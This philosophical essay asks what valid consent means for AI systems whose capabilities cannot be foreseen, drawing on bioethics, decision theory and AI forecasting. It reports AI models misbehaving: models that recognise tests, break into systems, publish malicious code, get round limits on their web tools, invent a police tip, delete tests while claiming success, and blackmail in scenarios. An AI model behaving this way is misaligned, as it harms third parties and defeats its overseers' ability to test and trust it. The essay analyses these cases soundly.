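# Consent to AI systems whose capabilities cannot be foreseen

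## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Most accounts hold that people must know what they are agreeing to. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers have studied consent mostly in settings where both sides can say fairly well what the permission covers, such as an operation, a sexual encounter or a loan of property. But artificial intelligence (AI) companies now rely on consent when they release systems, as online services or downloadable files, before anyone knows everything those systems can do. They seek it only from users, by asking each to accept a page of terms.

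### A power to release someone from a duty

A surgeon who cuts open a stranger's abdomen commits a serious assault, but the same cut is ordinary medicine if the stranger has agreed to an appendectomy. Similarly, someone who drives off in a neighbour's car takes it without right unless the neighbour has agreed to lend it. Surgeons have a duty not to cut people, and drivers have a duty to leave other people's cars alone, but the person whom the duty protects can set it aside. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty. Consent can therefore fail, because a person may say yes, and even sign, without releasing anyone from the duty.

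Richard Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that consent cancels only a duty owed to the person who consents. Suppose a woman lets a friend eat her salad, but the friend has promised a third person not to touch it. Eating it wrongs the third person but not the woman. Some duties to the person who consents also survive. If a patient agrees to either of two operations, a surgeon who performs one while believing the other is much better for the patient breaches a separate duty of care. Likewise, a company with its user's permission may still owe that user care, and it owes everyone else whatever it owed them before.

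Consent also has a scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person agrees to another's act "under a certain description". Agreeing to have an appendix removed does not permit the surgeon to take a kidney, and lending a car for the weekend does not permit the borrower to sell it. Whether a person can withdraw consent depends on the setting. Patients can usually change their minds about an invasive procedure after agreeing to it, but someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot.

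### The usual conditions

A common view in bioethics, which Dougherty reports but partly disputes, sets five conditions for valid consent. The person must be competent to make the decision and must make it voluntarily. The party seeking consent must disclose certain information (the disclosure condition), and the person must understand certain information (the understanding condition). The person must also actually agree, by a signature, a word or a gesture. "Informed consent" is the usual shorthand for consent that a competent person gives voluntarily and with adequate information.

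In three of Dougherty's examples, a person says yes but gives no valid permission because one of the conditions fails. Disclosure fails when a physician does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form. Voluntariness fails when an officer threatens a wrongly arrested protester with prison unless he joins a research study, and the protester agrees. Competence fails when a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that dulls thinking and lowers concern about risk, then proposes an operation, and the patient agrees because of the drug.

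Consent can be voluntary even when all the options are bad. Philosophers usually define coercion as, roughly, a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she consents. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug has almost no choice, but her doctor does nothing wrong by giving it to her once she agrees.

Disclosure is also distinct from understanding. A patient who is a specialist in her own disease may understand a treatment that nobody has explained to her, and a layman may hear a full explanation and understand little of it. People have long disagreed about how much a person must understand for her consent to be valid, and whether honest disclosure can be enough without understanding.

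The standard for valid consent also varies from case to case. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) observes that the law mostly treats consent as either present or absent, although its quality varies by degree with pressure, information and the capacity to use that information. Medical ethics makes some allowance for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the demand for full informed consent grows with the risk of an intervention, its impact on the patient's life and the controversy over the values at stake. A busy nurse drawing blood need not explain the remote dangers of a clean needle to a patient who is unaware of them, but she still may not hold down a patient who refuses.

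### Wanting, acquiescing, trusting and voting

In everyday English, "consent" can mean either a state of mind or an act, which causes confusion. I may be delighted to find that you borrowed my car, but my delight does not show that I gave you permission. According to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, the political philosopher distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act that can change people's rights. Someone can also perform the act without having the attitude, for example because they are too embarrassed to be the lone dissenter.

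Acquiescence is merely going along with something. Levinson and Pozen call this "assent", and it may or may not amount to valid consent. Clicking "accept" is at least assent. Silence is harder to interpret. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not object has consented, because by convention silence in that situation means consent. Without such a convention, a failure to protest does not show consent.

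Consent differs from both trust and promising. A patient can trust a surgeon completely without having agreed to any operation, or agree to one from a surgeon she distrusts because no other is on duty. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, notes that a promise chiefly binds the person who makes it, while consent chiefly authorises someone else to act. The two often occur together, as when a user accepts terms of service and both promises to pay and permits the company to read certain data.

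A vote differs from all of these because it helps to settle a matter for people who voted the other way. The phrase "the consent of the governed" blurs that difference. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes and John Locke derived the duty to obey the law from the agreement of those subject to it. As Simmons explains, if no government has authority over people who have not personally agreed to it, and a legitimate government needs authority over everyone, then a single refusal would make it illegitimate. Hobbes, Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau avoided this problem by letting the majority choose the government, which leaves some people under a government they never accepted. On a charitable reading, the founders had unanimously agreed to abide by the majority's choice, but that would not mean their descendants had agreed. Simmons points out that one person's consent can bind another only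 in special circumstances, such as when the second has authorised the first to act for them.

The other solution was to count living in a country as tacit consent to its government. David Hume's reply, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), was that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by leaping into the ocean. Individual permission is given by a particular person for a particular act, and it concerns that person's own claims. The consent of the governed, if it exists, gives a public body authority even over dissenters, so political authorisation is not simply the sum of many individual permissions, though it may have merits of its own.

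### Why require consent at all

Requiring consent lets one non-expert veto what any number of experts recommend, so the requirement needs a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent reviews seven. Protection, autonomy and the prevention of abuse are the three that bear most directly on products people accept with a click.

One argument for consent is that it protects people, who generally know their own interests better than a professional does and care about them more. Asking them first guards research subjects against overzealous investigators and patients against careless or overconfident doctors. But sometimes the doctor plainly does know better, and consent protects people only as well as they can judge the danger. In studies of anonymised health records, the main risk is a data leak, which few patients can assess, so getting each patient's signature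 may add very little protection compared with good security. Much of the risk in complicated software seems to be of this kind.

Autonomy, roughly the control a person has over their own life, became the leading defence of requiring consent in the 1970s. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress compare an autonomous person, acting on a self-chosen plan, to an independent government setting its own policies. Autonomy explains why doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even though protecting his health would favour forcing it on him. It also explains why information matters to consent, because a choice made in ignorance fits poorly into a person's plan.

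This account does less well with refusals. Suppose a man refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His decision is not autonomous on this account, yet medical practice forbids forcing the operation on him. A refusal based on ignorance can evidently keep a duty in place even when consent based on equal ignorance would not remove it. This asymmetry matters for people who would object to a technology they barely understand.

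People may also want something from consent besides control. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey 2022) gives the example of a wife who can raise a physical barrier at will against her husband's unwanted advances. She has all the control she could ask for, but something is still badly wrong if he pays no attention to whether she agrees. However, the argument concerns close relationships, and it less obviously applies to a customer and a software company.

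According to the third defence, consent requirements exist to prevent assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. On this view, an honest doctor who explains an operation well has done her part even if the patient misunderstands. But most people think a doctor who notices a crucial misunderstanding should at least try again, and not because they suspect her of fraud.

In ordinary medicine, these defences mostly support the same conduct. They support different conduct when the party seeking consent does not know what will happen either. A company that openly admits it does not know what its product will do has not deceived anyone on that point, but the admission leaves its customers hardly better able to judge the danger or fit the product into their own plans.

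### Three grades of not knowing

A person can fail to know what they are agreeing to in several ways, and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, can be used to sort them. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes. The standard method assigns each outcome a value *u* and a probability *p*, and scores the option as *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃. This calculation requires a full list of outcomes and a probability for each.

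With **known outcomes and known odds**, a person knows what could happen and how likely each outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) limits this category, strictly speaking, to textbook dice and coins. In practice, people treat odds as known when long experience supports them, as with the failure rate of a machine part that has been in use for years. A surgeon with good records of past operations can come close to giving a patient known outcomes and odds.

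With **known outcomes and unknown odds**, people can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities, or know them only as a range, such as a 0.1 to 0.4 chance of rain. Experts guessing how often a new type of component will fail are closer to this position.

With **outcomes nobody has thought of**, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not that it might become a pest itself and eat native plants. Because that outcome is not on her list, she has given it no probability, not even a low or vague one. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness, a term that also covers things a decision-maker has merely overlooked. The category here includes only the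 extreme case, in which no one else could have filled the gap either. According to Steele and Stefánsson, early industrialists could not have considered a global greenhouse effect because it was well beyond the science of the time.

People can still learn to recognise situations in which surprises are likely, even when they have no idea what the surprises will be. A company can disclose the odds it knows and say when it does not know them. If nobody has thought of an outcome, the company can disclose only that unforeseen outcomes are possible.

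### Ana and Ben

In a hypothetical case, Ana signs up in January for an AI agent, a program that carries out plain-language instructions by using websites and other software itself. Its maker advertises help with email, appointments and shopping. Ana scrolls past the terms, one of which allows for new features, and clicks "accept".

By June the maker has updated the underlying model twice, and other companies have added tools that let the agent make payments and use home cameras. Ana asks the agent to get her cheaper home insurance. It gathers footage from her doorbell camera, messages from the street's group chat and public records, and works out which houses stand empty and when. It then sends an insurer a comparison that ranks her house as the safest. Ana's premium falls, while her neighbour Ben, who travels for work and has never used the agent, has to pay more. Neither Ana nor anyone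 at the maker expected the agent to do this.

In January the maker had decent figures on how often the agent booked the wrong appointment. It knew that a stranger might trick the agent into revealing Ana's email, though not how likely that was. A dossier on the neighbours was on nobody's list. It may even be unclear whether the agent already had this capability in January, unnoticed, or gained it with an update. (A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone has tested for it.)

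Ana is a competent adult who agreed to something, and nobody threatened her. Ben never agreed to anything or appointed Ana to agree for him. Whose agreement, if anyone's, could make this release permissible? The maker could point to Ana's click in January or ask her again in June. It could also try to ask Ben, argue that both would have said yes if they had known enough, or ask a public authority to decide for everyone.

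## How much of an AI system's behaviour can be foreseen at release

Nobody at the company behind Ana's agent expected it to compile a dossier on her neighbours, but perhaps somebody could have. If competent testing would have revealed this behaviour, the company was careless, and the remedy is to test properly and tell Ana the result. A developer may also know of a fault and not disclose it, which is a failure of candour rather than foresight. Consent to the unknown is a separate problem only where careful people could not have foreseen the behaviour.

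### Smooth averages and uneven abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. They track its progress with a number called the loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, it scores −log *p* on that token. The loss is the average of those scores, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a simple curve as developers spend more computation *C* on training:

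*L*(*C*) ≈ (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Using ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting amount. In 2023 OpenAI used a similar curve to predict the final loss of its GPT-4 model from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

Users care about particular abilities, however, and the loss is an average over all the text, most of which is ordinary grammar and familiar phrases. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from hopeless to competent at it while the loss barely changes.

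Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on some arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply. This was alarming because safe results from a small model would be no guide to whether a larger one had dangerous abilities.

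Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives credit only when all 20 tokens of an answer are right, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* will score about *p*²⁰. As *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the score rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

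I think this reply is right about the graphs but only partly reassuring. Partial credit lets a developer foresee an ability only if they already know which ability to measure. Outside the laboratory, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because a hacking tool that nearly works still can't break into a system.

Later work made prediction look harder again. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its Claude models still lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

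### Forecasts against results

Forecasters can extrapolate from test scores, revenue and their own judgement as well as from the loss. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of results with earlier predictions, including some Todd made as a member of a forecasting panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
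| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
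| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the "Millennium Prize" class | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

All five forecasts were too slow, but the errors are not independent, because each forecast depends on the general pace of progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between it and the older trend. People who simply extended the faster trend did well. By one estimate Todd cites, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wild when it came out. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

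The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. As a baseline, 111 problems on a list of Paul Erdős's problems moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some only because someone rediscovered or checked an old solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

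AI's mathematical results surprised specialists as much as everyone else. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens described one result as something he had thought was "complete science fiction". Daniel Litt had bet against AI writing a paper fit for a top journal, in a wager that grew out of a March 2025 social media thread. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium-type solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in tests such as FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

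People can anticipate an AI capability for decades and still be surprised by when it arrives. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people had for decades named solving this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yet a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

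Forecasts of the overall pace are also little help in predicting particular cases. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, so it evidently did not know in advance which ones would yield results.

### What changes after release

Even a developer that measured its model perfectly on release day would not know what its customers will be using a year later, most obviously because the developer changes the model. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude on a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. That update was an improvement, but a customer who agrees to "future updates" has no assurance that the next one will be.

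People can also get better results from a model without changing it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions raised an existing OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model already had the ability, but earlier testers had not known how to bring it out, so a failed test does not prove that a model can't do something. Tools have a similar effect. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's finding that scaffolding (software that lets a model search, run code and work in stages) remains a key factor in what AI systems can do. With search or code execution, for example, they are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Outside companies build many of these tools, as they did for Ana's agent,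 so the model's developer may not know that the tools exist.

The public also finds uses that developers did not anticipate. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) gave general-purpose language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each defendant would reoffend, a task nobody had built the models for. As the models got larger, their accuracy approached that of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and they increasingly shared its tendency to predict wrongly that Black defendants would reoffend. A developer that had thought of this use could have tested for the bias, but no developer can think of every question that millions of people will ask.

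Interaction between systems is probably the hardest source of surprise to test for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them, although they could not communicate and had no instruction to collude. An inspector examining one program on its own would have found nothing wrong. The problem should be worse with agents that can write to each other, but there is little evidence from real use. For instance, four break-ins to real computer systems that Anthropic investigated in 2026 each involved a single copy of Claude working alone.

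### Tests that models recognise

Even on release day, a test of how a model tends to behave samples only some of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the sample is biased.

Recent models often detect tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. It may still have behaved exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts,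 compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct the scores without such an estimate.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they detect an evaluation. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its performance substantially, and the correct purpose and an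 incorrect one had opposite effects. The gap may therefore depend on what a model infers the examiner is looking for, which could bias a score in either direction, so a developer cannot reliably correct for it by lowering test results by a fixed amount.

Mistaking a real situation for a simulation has done more visible damage than the reverse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was re-created, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the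 model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The forecast for mathematics had also been right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed.

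### The website incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real computer systems during tests and internal use without anyone intending them. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

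In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four break-ins, which happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in those tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no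 permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Yet before the assessment, Anthropic had already reported milder versions of the same faults in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. One Claude model had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation, and another had searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords and keys. The company therefore describes the break-ins as more severe cases of known faults. That sounds right to me, though the company has an obvious interest in describing them this way.

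Anthropic also had trouble finding out what its models had already done. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins but missed a fourth from January 2026. The fourth came to light only after staff noticed in August that the search had skipped some transcripts. The company then scanned a broader set of roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

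### What developers do foresee

Developers find a good deal when they test their systems, so a sceptic could fairly say that "unforeseeable" is an excuse for companies that do not look hard enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers tests of forbidden uses, of cheating on assigned tasks, and of what the models do when they control a computer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of studying more than 30 advanced systems, which is enough to see trends in fields such as biology and hacking. Testing sometimes also leads to fixes. Leading models resorted to blackmail in office scenarios invented by researchers, and Anthropic later reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in those scenarios.

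Capability thresholds need even less foresight. A developer decides in advance to add certain safeguards once a model can, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established whether the model had reached the threshold. This is a sensible way to act when the odds are uncertain, but it only works for dangers that someone has thought to write a threshold for.

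### Sorting the risks

Few risks of a new model have both known outcomes and known odds, but dishonest progress reports from coding agents come close. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one, the agent deleted a test it could not convert and then said it had converted the tests. A company could quote the 2% figure to customers, much as a surgeon quotes a complication rate, with the warning that it comes from particular models and users and may not hold after the next update.

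For most of the risks above, developers know what could happen but not how likely it is. The clearest example is an agent breaking into a computer system without permission. Developers knew this could happen and had seen smaller versions of it. They can now measure rates of 30% or 80% in a simulation, but Anthropic is unsure how far such figures apply to real use. Forecasts of when an ability will arrive also fall into this category.

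Finding an example of an outcome nobody had thought of is harder, because whether anyone had thought of it depends on how the outcome is described. By 2026 every developer had listed "an agent takes an action that nobody asked for" as a possible outcome, but probably none had listed "a model invents an eyewitness account for a homicide investigation". The dossier on Ben's street is similar. In January Ana's company could have truthfully told her that the agent might misuse personal information, and she would have learned almost nothing about what it was going to do to her neighbours.

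## What must be disclosed and understood

Even the dangers that the agent's maker knew about in January raise a problem, because the maker can disclose a danger without Ana understanding it. Suppose the terms warned, in plain words, that a stranger might trick the agent into revealing her email, and Ana scrolled past the warning. The maker has disclosed the risk, but she doesn't know about it. Philosophers disagree about whether she has permitted the maker to expose her email to that risk.

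### What the information is for

The disagreement starts from different ideas of why information matters to consent. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) that consenting to a treatment means authorising it autonomously, which requires substantially understanding it. The patient must understand the treatment's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. As Dougherty explains, on this view it does not matter where she learned these things. Doctors should still explain treatments, but only because this helps patients understand them.

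Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as successful communication between two people. The doctor discloses the relevant facts and the patient takes them in, so even a clear warning fails if it never reaches the patient. But they do not want every risk listed on the form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that building trust and deterring abuse require only that patients can easily get the information if they suspect abuse.

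Gopal Sreenivasan proposed a much lower standard in a 2003 article in *The Lancet*. He argued that a researcher should take reasonable steps to make sure people understand a trial, but that their consent can be valid even if she fails. They need to know only what it means to consent and roughly what will happen to them, such as a series of injections.

*Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich 2021) also combines full disclosure with minimal understanding, but for a different reason. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum 2013) describes a 1963 experiment in which three researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to see how quickly a weakened body would reject them. The doctor who obtained most of the consents called the injection a skin test for immunity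 and did not mention cancer. The researchers said they had wanted to spare the patients needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum argue that, even if the researchers meant well, the consent was invalid because they controlled the patients' decision by controlling what the patients knew, much as a blackmailer controls a decision with a threat.

They derive a test from this idea. The party seeking consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it bears on the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form he is likely to understand. But he needs to understand only that she is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she proposes to do. In one of their examples, Dawn, who has asthma, gets bored with a clear consent form after two minutes, goes back to watching television and joins the study anyway. Nobody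 controlled her decision, so her consent may be valid. On this view, Ana is in much the same position.

Millum and Bromwich's main argument against requiring more understanding uses the example of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the other version, she also knows about C but doesn't mention it. The volunteer hears and understands exactly the same things in both versions. They think his consent is clearly valid when the researcher doesn't know about C and clearly invalid when she hides it. If so, the difference can't be due to how much he understands.

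The argument shows that honest disclosure matters for its own sake, but it doesn't show that people can consent without understanding the risks, because the volunteer understands A and B in both versions. A better test would be a case in which nobody hides anything and the person is still unaware of the danger.

### Two ways for a "yes" to fail

Dougherty supplies such a case, but he begins with an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian gets hurt taking a short cut through the site. The officials can't simply reply that the pedestrian chose to walk there, because it also matters whether they publicised the danger and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

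Dougherty turns this thought into the Facilitative Duty Principle. If one person has a duty to help another decide, and her breach of that duty explains the other's choice, she cannot use that choice to justify interfering with his body or property. In Uninformed, the earlier case, a physician does not mention sterility to a patient before a prostate operation. The patient signs the consent form only because of that silence, so his signature does not justify the operation. If he had not cared about sterility, the silence would still have been negligent, but his consent would have been valid.

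The duty requires only reasonable steps and covers only information that the party seeking consent can reasonably be expected to have. It therefore excludes dangers nobody has discovered. A patient who chooses not to read a disclosure of reasonable length is responsible for his own ignorance. If he tries to understand a side effect and fails, he can sometimes still accept the risk, provided he knows roughly how bad it could be and how likely it is.

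In No Shared Language, mortar fire has partly destroyed a shelter and trapped a refugee. A medic could pull him out now, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. She could wait for engineers to free him safely, but there is a 10% chance the shelter will collapse and kill him first. Or she could prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush his foot. They share no language. The medic manages to ask by gestures whether she should move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

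The medic has hidden nothing and done everything anyone could ask of her. But the refugee does not know that moving him may paralyse him, or that engineers are on their way. Dougherty concludes that the refugee's thumbs-up is not valid consent, and therefore adds the Absolute Position Principle. If one person knows that another agreed only because he was not in a good enough position to decide, she cannot use his agreement as her justification, even if she could have done nothing to improve his position. The principle also explains why a young child cannot consent to surgery, however patiently the surgeon explains it.

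Dougherty defends the principle on the grounds that people need protection from one another but also need to be able to lower that protection for things they value. Too low a standard for consent leaves people without enough protection, while too high a standard makes them miss out on dealings they want.

Since the refugee can't validly consent, the medic must do what is best for him, as she would if he were unconscious. She can't leave things as they are, because the shelter may fall. A software company is rarely in that position. If Ana does not yet know enough to consent, the company can usually wait, and Ana can book her own appointments in the meantime.

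A thumbs-down would have carried more weight than the thumbs-up. Dougherty thinks it might have made it harder for the medic to justify moving the refugee, even though the refugee would have known no more about his situation. Similarly, staff might give anti-nausea medicine to a very drunk patient who asks for it, because it is good for him, but that does not entitle them to force it on him if he refuses. This fits the idea that consent lowers a protection by giving other people new permissions, and so needs safeguards against mistakes. Refusal leaves the protection in place, though refusing in ignorance can still be a serious mistake. Even so, a developer can't consistently dismiss objectors because they don't understand its technology while relying on the clicks of users who understand it no better.

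Dougherty tentatively adds that for a person's consent to be directed at an act, she must grasp, at least roughly, what kind of act she is permitting. She does not have to predict correctly what will be done. A patient who wrongly expects the doctor to photograph his stomach can still consent to a biopsy by saying that either is fine. Dougherty is less sure that even this minimum is necessary, because people can agree to be surprised.

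Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee does waive his right not to be moved, but that a separate duty of care limits what the medic may do. They say something similar about Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would put an electrical device in his brain. They think it may be wrong to enrol him even if his consent is valid, because he has so much at stake and probably doesn't understand the dangers.

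The two accounts often have the same practical implications, but they differ over what a doctor does wrong if she goes ahead. On Dougherty's account she lacks permission, while on the other she has permission but fails to look after the patient. Dougherty's description fits the refugee's case better. If he woke up paralysed and learned that engineers had been on their way, it would be strange to tell him that he had agreed to take the chance.

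### Ignorance and autonomy

All these writers accept that ignorance can spoil a decision, and many bioethicists would say that it does so by making the decision less autonomous. James Stacey Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues instead that ignorance undermines consent but not autonomy, which he understands as directing one's own decisions. Suppose a patient would never knowingly take a pill with sexual side effects. If his doctor lies about them to get him to take it, she is directing his decision. If she sincerely believes that there are none, he is directing it himself, even though the pill and his beliefs about it are the same in both cases.

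Taylor thinks consent requires more. He imagines a woman whose religion forbids anyone to break human skin intentionally. She agrees to a lung biopsy, believing it involves only a tube down her throat. She has made up her own mind, but she has not consented to being cut. The incision is a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have made her refuse. Taylor holds that ignorance of a deal-breaker about the procedure prevents consent, but ignorance of a better alternative does not.

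Faden and Beauchamp could fairly reply that Taylor uses "autonomy" in a narrower sense than they do. Taylor's view of consent is also awkward because it seems to invalidate the drug trial volunteer's consent if knowing about risk C would have made him refuse, even when no one knew about the risk. Millum and Bromwich regard consent in that case as plainly valid. On Taylor's view, a researcher could also follow every rule and never be sure that she had anyone's consent.

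### What trial participants understand

If valid consent requires real understanding, much medical research has gone ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 survey by Joffe and colleagues of American cancer patients in a range of trials. When asked whether the treatment in their trial had been proven the best for their type of cancer, 29% wrongly said yes and 40% were unsure. And 64% did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Researchers call part of this pattern the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake procedures meant to produce knowledge for care designed around their own needs.

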